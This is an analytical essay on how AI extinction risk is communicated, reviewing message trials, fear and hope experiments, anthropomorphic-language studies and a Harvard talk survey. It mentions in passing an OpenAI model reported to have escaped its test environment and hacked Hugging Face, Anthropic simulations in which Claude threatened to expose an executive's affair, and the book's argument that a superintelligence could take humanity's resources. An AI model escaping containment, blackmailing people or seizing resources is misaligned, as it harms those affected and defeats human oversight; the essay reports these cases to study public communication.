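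The essay's author thinks behaviour outside surveys confirms the trial's results. In February 2026, PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, held its largest protest yet, a march of about 300 people in London. In the same period, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But the two campaigns differed in more than their framing. Signing a petition takes less effort than travelling to London to march, and the residents were fighting a local decision that they could win. Their belief that they could succeed may explain the difference just as well as the subject of the campaign does.

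### Starting with jobs and moving on to catastrophe

A campaign can also begin with familiar harms and then bring in larger ones. Engagious tried this with conservative and liberal men and women in late July 2026. Its script started with present harms and moved on to catastrophic risks, citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, so agreement about jobs and children was not enough by itself to produce agreement about catastrophe.

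In August, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that future dangers had sounded like conjecture in the first round but now seemed real. The size of the effect is uncertain because the focus groups had no control group and the firm also made other changes to the script, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. But the reaction suggests that the rankings of October 2025 and March 2026 may be out of date, because campaigners did not yet have this incident to describe.

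In the first round, participants also supported six proposed rules, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This result helps Trippenbach and colleagues' case. If it holds for voters in general, campaigners can win support for rules that reduce extinction risk without convincing people of that risk. They still have to make people care enough to act on that support.

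### The hoped-for spillover

Trippenbach and colleagues expect pressure over narrow harms to produce general safety rules. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy eventually merged into a single cause. A scandal over chatbots and suicide could similarly lead a legislature to require safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Once those rules exist, lawmakers could extend them to catastrophic risks.

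The team does not claim this will happen automatically. A campaign could achieve only age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without creating any capacity to oversee AI companies. It could also lead the industry to dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic. The team therefore thinks communicators must present each harm as a sign that AI needs general oversight.

Even then, some safeguards designed to protect children may not work well against extinction risks. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* deliberately combines protection for children with a warning against irreversible loss of human control over the future. One of its demands is that companies test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. That requires psychologists and a way to study conversations, whereas testing whether a model can escape from a secure computer requires hackers. A legal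 duty to test, report incidents and admit outside auditors would be easier to extend to extinction risks than the tests themselves.

The declaration's polling also shows why support for a package is hard to interpret. Voters preferred the declaration's vision, which included human control, child safety, privacy and company accountability, to a fast and lightly regulated one by 80% to 10%. People who cared only about children and people who cared only about extinction would both have chosen the declaration's vision.

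### Whether 2026 bears it out

Recent laws seem to support the spillover argument. In 2025, California passed SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York enacted its own law on advanced AI that December, and Illinois added yearly independent audits in July 2026. The entrepreneur's essay cites these laws as signs that narrow harms can lead to broader rules, but calls the claim unproven.

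Some California lawmakers, however, were worried about catastrophe before the chatbot scandals. In 2024, before Setzer's death became news, the legislature passed SB 1047, a stronger bill, which the governor vetoed. SB 53 may have become law because the scandals had changed the political mood or because it required less of companies, so the passage of two laws in the same session does not show that one led to the other.

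Several responses to the scandals have been as narrow as the team feared. The chatbot company Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations, and two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. Neither measure creates an auditor or a testing regime. Local opposition to data centres has been far more powerful, delaying or blocking more than $156 billion of construction in 2025, but it mostly leads to planning decisions. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab had similarly described protests over specific AI harms as local and unconnected.

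Britain is a more encouraging case. After 14-year-old Molly Russell's suicide, which a coroner linked partly to online content, a campaign about children and social media contributed to the Online Safety Act. The act gave a regulator broad powers, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. Concern about one harm thus helped lead to regulation of others, although all of them involve what people see and do online. Meanwhile, Britain's general AI bill had stalled.

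So far, campaigning on narrow harms may have done more to defend general rules than to create them. In 2026 a coalition campaigned against federal preemption, a national law that would override the states' AI laws. ARI's *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI Commission to oppose preemption* reports more than 25,000 petitions and describes voters mobilising over children, workers and data centres. The state laws at stake include rules on both catastrophic risk and chatbots. If the coalition succeeds, a parent who signed because of an AI companion will also have helped to keep Illinois's audits, perhaps without knowing about them.

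## Fear, hope, named victims and human-like language: three wording experiments

According to the communication scholar Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, fear moves people to act only when they also believe that something can be done. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), Witte sought to explain why fear appeals, messages meant to persuade people by frightening them, sometimes fail. People who face a risk try to control either the danger or their own fear, she wrote in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995). They tackle the danger if they strongly believe that something can be done, and otherwise avoid the subject, play it down or reject the message. Someone who reads that AI may kill everyone may write to her senator if she believes that safety audits would prevent this. If she thinks nothing would help, she is more likely to decide that the article exaggerated.

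Trippenbach and colleagues compared message themes such as jobs, children and extinction. Three other experiments changed how a text presented AI or its dangers, by varying the emotional tone, the victim or the verbs.

### A fearful, a hopeful and a mixed article

For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger compared fearful and hopeful messages about AI risk. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles warned that AI was advancing fast and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping human control. The fearful article dealt only with these risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

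The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fearful article's readers rated existential risk a 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who answered 1 was a third of the control group's. If each group had about 300 people, roughly 27 readers chose 7, compared with 6 people in the control group, and the true increase is probably between 3 and 11 percentage points. Roniger found that the article raised perceived risk mainly by making people afraid, but that the effect was smaller because readers found it less credible.

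In Roniger's experiment, readers of the fearful article also gave the most support to a six-month moratorium on some AI development. Across the sample, people who felt afraid after reading were more likely to support the moratorium, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to.

Results for regulation were different. Participants said whether they wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's, and the hopeful article raised it most. But the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that hope works better than fear here, contrary to an automatic summary of Roniger's post.

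The hopeful article did well at least partly because its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the text more believable. The feeling of hope does not seem to have produced the article's lead, as readers who felt more *fear* were the ones more likely to support regulation. The description of a remedy may therefore have been what helped, and a writer could add one to quite a grim article.

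This explanation is less secure than the comparison between the articles. Roniger randomised which article people read, but not how effective they thought regulation would be. Someone who already likes regulation will probably also say that it works. There was only one article for each tone, so other differences between the texts may have mattered. Roniger also advises caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses.

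A European survey analysis, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), points in a similar direction. It found that support for legal rules on AI depended largely on whether people thought current EU policy was adequate, more than directly on ideology. These are correlations, and they involve a different belief. A person can think today's rules are too weak without thinking that new ones would work, and a campaign for new rules probably needs people to believe both. A hopeful article could strengthen the second belief but weaken the first, by giving the impression that capable people are already dealing with the problem. That might be why hopeful readers were less supportive of a pause.

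### How well the theory of fear fits

Roniger's results support Witte's emphasis on efficacy, but they show little sign of the backfire she was trying to explain. Readers of the fearful article were more worried and more supportive of both policies than the control group. Readers of the fearful article and of the hopeful one were also more likely to say they would look for information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. People trying to control their fear should have wanted to avoid the subject. The lower credibility of the fearful article could be a mild form of rejection, but readers may simply have noticed that it was one-sided.

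The experiment also covered only one of two kinds of efficacy. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, which uses Witte's model, separates response efficacy, the belief that a remedy works, from self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. Roniger's question about how well regulation would work measures response efficacy. A reader could be sure that a federal agency would make AI safer and still have no idea how to help create one. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who told the Associated Press that he could do nothing to control AI, seems to have lacked self-efficacy.

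Supporting a policy in a survey takes no effort, and fear appeals have a weaker record of changing behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one study had measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw a frightening flipchart were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination than people who saw the same information without the fear appeal. Vaccination should be an easy case for fear appeals, because the remedy exists and a person can get it in an afternoon.

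AI campaigners cannot get a settled answer on whether fear appeals work from public health, where researchers have argued about them for decades. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, which campaigns against drug abuse, considers them ineffective.

Roniger noticed that Republicans perceived more risk from AI than other participants but supported regulation less, so more fear would have been a poor way to win their support. Their greater concern fits the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, although Democrats had become more worried than Republicans by autumn 2026. A voter who already sees the danger but dislikes federal agencies objects to the proposed remedy. A message proposing legal liability for AI companies might work better with that voter, though Roniger did not test this.

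### One victim or many

Tabi Ward led the second experiment as an honours thesis, and her team described it in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*. The team had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one of four AI dangers: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on how many people were affected. The team drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them to be similar in length and tone.

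The idea comes from research on the identifiable victim effect. In *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) start from the common belief that people will spend more to save identified victims than to save the same number of statistical ones. They discuss four possible causes, including that an identified person is more vivid. A 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov found that the effect was limited to a single victim and driven by empathy. The psychologist Gilad Feldman later repeated the experiment with 2,003 Americans.

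Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading. Concern rose after every story, and it rose 0.06 points more when the story had an individual victim, with a plausible range from about 0.01 to 0.11.

Ward's team used mediation analysis to ask why. The method splits an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate factor, here vividness, and a part that does not:

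1. The *total effect* is the difference in concern between the two versions. The team coded the individual victim as 1 and the statistics as 2, so the total effect was −0.06, because concern was lower with statistics.
2. The analysis estimates how much the version changed readers' ratings of vividness, and how strongly vividness went with concern among people who read the same version. Multiplying the two gives the *indirect effect*, which was −0.04.
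3. The *direct effect* is what remains, −0.06 − (−0.04) = −0.02.

On these figures, vividness accounts for about two-thirds of a small difference.

The text of the team's post says that stories of individual victims were more vivid than statistical ones, but a chart caption says they were less vivid. The mediation figures support the text. Replacing an individual victim with statistics lowered concern through its effect on vividness, so if vivid stories raise concern, the statistical stories must have been less vivid. The caption could be right only if vivid stories lowered concern, which would contradict the team's explanation. The caption also numbers the groups 0 and 1, while the analysis numbers them 1 and 2, so someone probably mixed up the labels.

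Ward's team goes too far in concluding that vividness fully explained the effect. It bases this on the direct effect not being statistically significant, but that effect's standard error was 0.03, so its plausible range runs from about −0.08 to +0.04, which includes the entire total effect. Vividness is also only a rating that readers gave, and those who were worried by a story for some other reason may have called it vivid afterwards.

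Some independent evidence supports the mechanism. In an experiment in *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, half of 105 volunteers wrote down three bad consequences for each of five risky situations, such as ignoring a medical problem, while the other half did arithmetic. The paper concludes that mental images of harm make a risk seem larger by causing negative feelings and stress.

The evidence for the identifiable victim effect in general is less secure. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated a well-known 2007 study, using hypothetical donations, and did not find the effect. Ward's result concerns worry about AI, so the failed replication does not directly refute it. But a 0.06-point difference in a field with a replication problem is weak support for a campaign.

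The analysis included perceived controllability as a second possible mediator, which matters for Witte's theory. Reading about an individual victim did not make the risk feel any more controllable (an indirect effect of 0.002, indistinguishable from zero). Vivid stories therefore seem to add threat without adding efficacy, so their writers would have to describe a remedy separately.

### Why extinction has no single victim

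A campaigner against deepfakes can name a real person and describe what happened to her. Extinction from AI has not happened, and if it did, everyone alive would be a victim. A story about one victim would be vivid but would leave out what distinguishes extinction from an ordinary death. The campaigner would also have to invent the victim, which makes it easy for a sceptic to call the story science fiction.

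A story about an invented victim also has to specify how the victim dies. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI, spread over many possible scenarios. A story about a woman who dies when an AI system releases an engineered virus describes only one of them, which might have a 1% chance. Readers can reasonably find that scenario far-fetched and then, with less reason, dismiss the others too. One commenter on the post similarly worried that warnings about takeover by advanced AI seemed to backfire when they were too specific.

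Ward's most compelling story partly gets round the problem. It was about an individual victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. Unlike the other stories, which came from news reports, it was hypothetical and set in the future. So an invented victim can work, at least for a weapon that people already know about. But this is a single story, and nerve agents are frightening with or without AI.

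When a danger has no victim to point to yet, the team suggests describing a concrete chain of events. It compares two examples. In the first, a well-known thought experiment, someone asks an AI to copy a strawberry exactly, down to the cells. In the second, AI systems able to do human work could earn money, rent more computers and multiply into the billions. Most people can more easily see why the second might be dangerous. Another commenter objected that the strawberry example was meant to illustrate a technical problem, not to worry anyone, and that raising concern is a good aim only if readers also learn something true. By that standard, a vivid story about the wrong mechanism would fail even if it scored well.

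Climate researchers have tried something close to naming a future victim. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report on climate change, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or a letter supposedly from their own future child. Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither detectably changed support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity.

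*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports a similar gap. In two preregistered experiments, AI-generated simulations tailored to each participant made the long-term consequences of science funding and satellite policy feel closer than a text written by experts did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The simulations changed attitudes less reliably. The paper notes that science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites and that people's views of it depended more on ideology. By late 2026 AI was in the news constantly and had begun to divide the parties, so vivid personal stories about it may well meet the same resistance.

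### The dispute over human-like language

Many writers describe AI systems as if they were people who think, want and decide. Researchers call this anthropomorphic language, and critics say it gives readers a false picture. Emily Bender objects that the word "hallucination" suggests the system perceives things. Others fear that such language leads people to overestimate AI, and so worry too much about their jobs or trust facial recognition too readily. Children, elderly people and people with illnesses might come to rely on a chatbot as they would on a friend.

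Plain language can also mislead. A common way to avoid human-like language is to describe the AI system as a tool that somebody uses, so that "the model writes a report" becomes "a company uses the model to write a report". For most products this is more accurate. But Anthropic has published simulations in which its model Claude, without being told to, threatened to reveal an executive's affair. It would be false to write that somebody "used the model for blackmail", and doing so would hide the behavior that worried the researchers.

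Both sides mostly assume that word choice changes what readers believe. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 815 Americans between January and May 2026. The team, based mainly at New York University, recruited people without a background in computer science and paid them $16.50 each. It randomly assigned them to one of five packets, each with three articles totaling about seven or eight pages, and excluded those who got more than two of nine reading questions wrong.

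Two packets were about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two were about the recommendation systems that suggest films or products. For each subject, one packet described the systems in human-like language and the other in plain language. In one article, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet consisted of unedited articles about catastrophic risks. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, loss of human control, replacement of doctors and teachers, safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society.

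### Evidence for no effect

When an ordinary significance test finds no difference between wordings, either the wording has no effect or the study was too small to detect one, and the test can't show which. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times:

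- With 60 heads, the result is about 7.5 times as likely if the coin is biased, so the Bayes factor for bias is 7.5.
- With 50 heads, the result is about 7.7 times as likely if the coin is fair. This is real evidence *against* bias.
- With 55 heads, the result is almost equally likely either way, and the tosses have settled nothing.

A significance test of whether the coin is fair would give a result of "not significant" for both 50 and 55 heads, although only 50 heads is good evidence that the coin is fair.

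Nobody knows in advance how large an effect AI wording would have, if any, so Hou and colleagues assumed a bell curve of possible effects centred on zero, with a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale. Following a common convention, they treat Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 as weak or inconclusive evidence, above 3 as moderate and above 10 as strong.

With the two technologies combined, the data favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, by factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The result was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. For fear of losing control, the factor in favour of no effect was 7.1. The reported averages and P values imply that human-like wording changed agreement on that question by about 0.03 points, with a plausible range from −0.08 to +0.14.

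These numbers are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The team repeated the analysis for each technology with a bell curve half as wide, which assumes smaller effects. The number of outcomes with at least moderate evidence for no effect then fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. No outcome switched to moderate evidence that wording matters. The paper calls the results "generally consistent", but they agree only in direction, since the evidence for no effect was weaker in the second analysis.

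The critics could also reply that participants read too little plain prose for it to have an effect. Nearly nine in ten participants had used a chatbot, and they had presumably read for years about AI that thinks and learns. Half an hour of reading may not undo that. Replacing "the model thinks" with "the model processes" in one article probably will not noticeably change its readers' views. Editors may still prefer "processes" because it is more accurate.

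### What the catastrophe articles changed

The fifth packet served as a check on whether reading could change anyone's views within one session. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of the blackmail simulations. Its 97 readers finished with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (about 37). Their views on who is responsible for harm and on whether AI will replace workers hardly changed.

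On loss of human control, the packet's central subject, the result was officially inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 0.68. Agreement that humans might lose control even fell slightly. The other groups' answers explain this odd result:

| Average change after reading | Catastrophe articles | Language models (human-like, plain) | Recommendation systems (human-like, plain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.13, +0.13 | +0.10, +0.05 |
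| Testing can prevent problems | −0.32 | +0.18, +0.27 | +0.16, +0.13 |
| Humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.29, −0.41 | −0.75, −0.69 |

Hou and colleagues compared the catastrophe readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, but the questions on control and testing had changed. Before reading, participants judged mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were harder to accept, and it fell least among people who had read about catastrophe.

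All five groups had started out almost level, so the catastrophe readers ended up about 0.2 points more worried about losing control than the readers of the language model packets. The plausible range runs from just above zero to about 0.4, which is modest evidence that the articles had the expected effect. The same comparison puts the loss of confidence in testing at about half a point, larger than the paper's own figure of a third of a point.

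It is also unclear whether alarming articles lead people to talk about AI as if it were human, because the evidence is weaker than the paper says. Participants described one picture of a chatbot conversation before reading and a different one afterwards, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that people who read about catastrophe used more such phrases afterwards, with a Bayes factor of 2.671. By their own thresholds, anything below 3 is weak. Someone who started out thinking an increase as likely as not should now put the chance at 2.671/3.671, or 73%. The change of picture may also have affected the descriptions.

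### Alarm and faith in the remedy

The three experiments suggest that what a text claims matters more than its style. Reading seven pages about catastrophe lowered opinions of AI by 0.4 points, while describing an individual victim raised concern by 0.06 points and human-like verbs had no detectable effect. The texts differed greatly in length and the scales were not the same, so only the rough order of the effects is informative. Roniger's experiment varied content as well as tone, because her hopeful article gave readers information about remedies that the fearful one left out.

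This makes the drop in confidence in testing the most awkward result for campaigners. Many of the rules they want depend on tests, including the independent safety standards that most Americans support. Frightening articles that persuade people that tests do not work could weaken support for the most popular remedy. According to Witte's theory, some readers would then turn away from the subject altogether.

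Hou and colleagues did not ask about regulation, so this is a conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. Readers who think tests miss dangers may want stricter tests or a pause. Roniger's fearful article raised support for a federal regulator above the control group's, so any loss of faith in the remedy did not cancel out the effect of the added fear. Some loss of confidence may also be justified. One question was how far testing can stop people from using AI for harmful purposes, and a well-informed person might answer "to a small extent".

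Communicators may be able to limit the damage by explaining what a test achieved. The blackmail simulations can be read as proof that AI models are out of control, or as evidence that researchers found a dangerous behaviour before it hurt a real executive. Both readings are reasonable, but the second gives readers something to support. Roniger's mixed article is the closest thing to a trial of this approach. It raised perceived risk less than the fearful article did, and it did not produce clearly more support for regulation than either of the other articles.

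## Arguing for extinction risk directly: a book talk at Harvard

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants people who expect superintelligence to cause human extinction to say so plainly. The message tests described so far mostly count against this advice, since short texts about extinction moved people less than texts about jobs or the environment. But some of MIRI's reasons do not depend on how well the message performs in tests. A talk at Harvard in March 2026 also provided a rare measurement of an audience that heard the argument for about an hour.

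### The argument of the book

MIRI worked mainly on technical research until about 2022 and then turned to warning people about the dangers of AI. Its president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which starts from how companies make AI. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers until the model gives good answers, so engineers grow a model more than they design it, and they cannot read its goals from the numbers. Training also shapes drives only indirectly. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugary food contained energy, and humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides none. An AI trained to please people could likewise develop drives that, once it is powerful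 enough, it can best satisfy in ways unrelated to human welfare. People destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land, and a superintelligence could take the resources that humans need for a similar reason, without hating anyone. Humans would lose the conflict, although nobody can predict how, just as one can be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human without knowing its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that countries must act together to stop anyone from building superintelligence with methods like today's.

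Someone can accept the first step and doubt the later ones, but the title makes little allowance for such doubt. One otherwise sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, would insert "probably" before "dies". But people don't have to accept the conclusion to act on it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said the book's proposals were worth serious consideration, though he doubted that AI is on course to cause extinction.

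### Reasons for saying it plainly

MIRI wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argued that lawmakers normally trade and compromise, and will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that the alternative would kill everyone, including their own children. It also saw a gap to fill, because many people at other organisations agreed with it in private but said something milder in public.

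Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons not to campaign on deepfakes, jobs or data centres' water use instead of extinction. The most important is that these problems call for different remedies. A law against deepfakes, for example, would leave companies free to build superintelligence. Soares grants that remedies for different dangers overlap somewhat, and independent audits are one example. But concern about deepfakes, however great, does not justify a worldwide ban on superintelligence. For a campaigner who wants such a ban, this argument holds even if messages about extinction do worst in every test, though it is much weaker for someone who would be content with audits.

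The second reason is honesty. A campaigner who expects AI to kill everyone but talks about its water use will argue in ways that seem slightly off, and listeners will notice. This does not apply to people who care about both problems. The third reason is that there may not be enough time to lead the public from familiar harms to superintelligence over many years.

Soares's remaining reason is that frank talk gets a better reception. The evidence for this empirical claim is thin and comes largely from private meetings. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares recalls a dinner where people worried about AI would tell an elected official only that it might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that the process could start within three years. Soares also reports that MIRI asked about seven national security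 professionals to endorse the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. However, few of the celebrities MIRI wrote to replied, and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book privately.

A disagreement over SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares pointed out that the extinction message had not reached politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance, since they discussed AI regulation in terms of competition with China and protection for established firms. A bill that mostly required annual safety reports may even have made the danger harder to believe. Soares admits that both he and the drafter could fit the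 events to what they already thought. The book's endorsements later impressed the drafter, who noted, however, that they showed only that frankness worked in 2025 and that it might not have worked in 2023.

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. Some journalists called it a must-read, while others dismissed it. MIRI (2025) thought it was too early to judge the book's impact confidently. In its communications strategy, MIRI had acknowledged that it was new to this work and very likely making some mistakes.

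### Everyday words and real incidents

The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, gives gentler advice. Its *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting from values that everyone shares, such as wanting cars not to blow up. It suggests saying "human extinction" instead of "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment". It advises speakers to listen first, because a person's fear of unemployment may really be a fear of losing control over their own life, which leads naturally to the larger subject. It also advises them to admit uncertainty and offer some hope, so that they don't leave people feeling hopeless.

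None of this requires hiding a belief in extinction risk, so most of it is compatible with MIRI's advice. The two differ more over which harms to mention. The Center for AI Safety proposes citing real incidents, including deepfake frauds that fooled executives, AI models that resorted to blackmail despite their safety training, and a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide. The blackmail supports the book's argument directly, because a model did something its makers had tried to prevent. In the deepfake frauds, the software did what a criminal wanted, so a speaker who moves from them to extinction is changing the subject, and a sceptical listener may well notice. Engagious's participants found future dangers more real after hearing about an incident more like the blackmail, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment.

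MIRI has a harder time offering hope, because its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls for a globally coordinated ban on superintelligence and warns that oversight by the United States and a few allies would not be enough. Readers may therefore have little confidence in their own ability to help (self-efficacy). The Center for AI Safety suggests that people write to their elected representatives and tell them that AI will affect their vote.

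### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the book's case in a public lecture at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, moderated the event, and the two of them surveyed the audience for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then talked with Kestin for about 35. Kestin raised objections, including that chatbots learn from human writing and so may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

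About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey on their phones beforehand, and 113 answered the same questions afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two surveys. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.

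With each range counted as its midpoint, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer. The median's rise from 50% to 70% makes the change look much larger than it was, because the median could only jump from one midpoint to the next, and a few people crossing the 60% line can be enough to move it. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, about seven people.

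Chance is a poor explanation for the rise. If the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, 29 or more would have gone up only about once in 17,000 tries. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis that each of these people had a 29-in-35 chance of going up, compared with the hypothesis that the chance was one half. They took 29 in 35 from the results themselves, which gives the largest possible ratio. Treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible in advance lowers the ratio to about 590 to 1. That is still strong evidence that people tended to go up, but it doesn't show why they did.

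### Newcomers and experts

After the event, people also said how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments for existential risk from AI. Converted from percentages into numbers of people, the results were as follows:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
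| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all before the event, and moved up.

None of the ten self-described experts moved up. If they had been as likely to move up as everyone else (29 of 79, or 37%), there would have been only about a 1% chance of this, so experts were probably harder to persuade. Only two of them changed their answers, which is too few to be good evidence that the event made experts less worried. Experts may also have been no harder to persuade than people who had heard "a great deal". If they shared that group's 22% chance of moving up, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did.

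A survey of AI experts had a similar result. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts were slightly more concerned after reading articles on AI safety, but the change was too small to be sure the articles had any effect.

Newcomers may have changed their views most because they were hearing good arguments for the first time, while experts had taken those arguments into account years earlier. Or newcomers may have changed their views most because they did not know the best replies. Both explanations fit the table, but if the first is right, most of the rise should survive when the newcomers later hear a capable sceptic.

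The confidence results give some support to the second. On a five-point scale, newcomers' confidence in their own estimates rose by 0.8 points, more than any other group's. Kestin and Soares take rising confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But experts disagree widely about this risk, and a newcomer who learned that might reasonably become less sure. All the groups started with similar estimates, and by the end people with less prior exposure tended to give higher ones than people with more. The survey included no questions about what people had learned, so it measured persuasion but not whether the audience left better informed.

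### How much the talk itself changed

The audience had chosen to attend a lecture on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before Soares spoke they already put the risk at about one in two. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%, but their survey did not ask them to assume, as the Harvard question did, that companies would proceed unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore give a high answer at Harvard and still think the overall risk is low. The event also cannot test the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that thoughts of death drive people away from extinction messages, because anyone affected that way would probably have stayed at home.

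Forty of the 129 initial respondents answered only the first survey, perhaps because they left early or lost interest. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The study had no control group, and there is a serious possibility of a demand effect, in which people give the answer they think is wanted. They answered in the same room as the speaker, minutes after a discussion of why the number should be high. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, does not remove it. Newcomers' answers moved more than experts' did, but this does not rule out a demand effect, because people without a settled view are easier both to inform and to lead.

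Soares was the speaker, a co-author of the study and the president of an organisation that wants such talks to work. That is no reason to think the figures are wrong, and the main questions came from earlier surveys by other people, but it would help if someone else repeated the study. A repeat would be more useful if it also tested a version of the talk that followed the Center for AI Safety's advice. The Harvard audience heard only the blunt version, so even a perfect measurement of its effect would not show that bluntness works better than the alternatives.

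### One sentence, several audiences

The Harvard survey also asked people whether they agreed with the May 2023 statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, and several pollsters have used the same sentence. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked American adults about it on 2 and 3 June 2023. YouGov asked 1,001 American voters from 18 to 21 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*. YouGov ran the poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, which published the result in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. Public First's *AI Safety* gives a lower figure.

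| Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|
| US adults, June 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | 59% |
| US voters, July 2023 (YouGov) | 70% |
| General public (Public First) | 48% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | About 40% |
| Harvard lecture audience, March 2026, before the talk | 93% |
| The same audience, after the talk | 96% |

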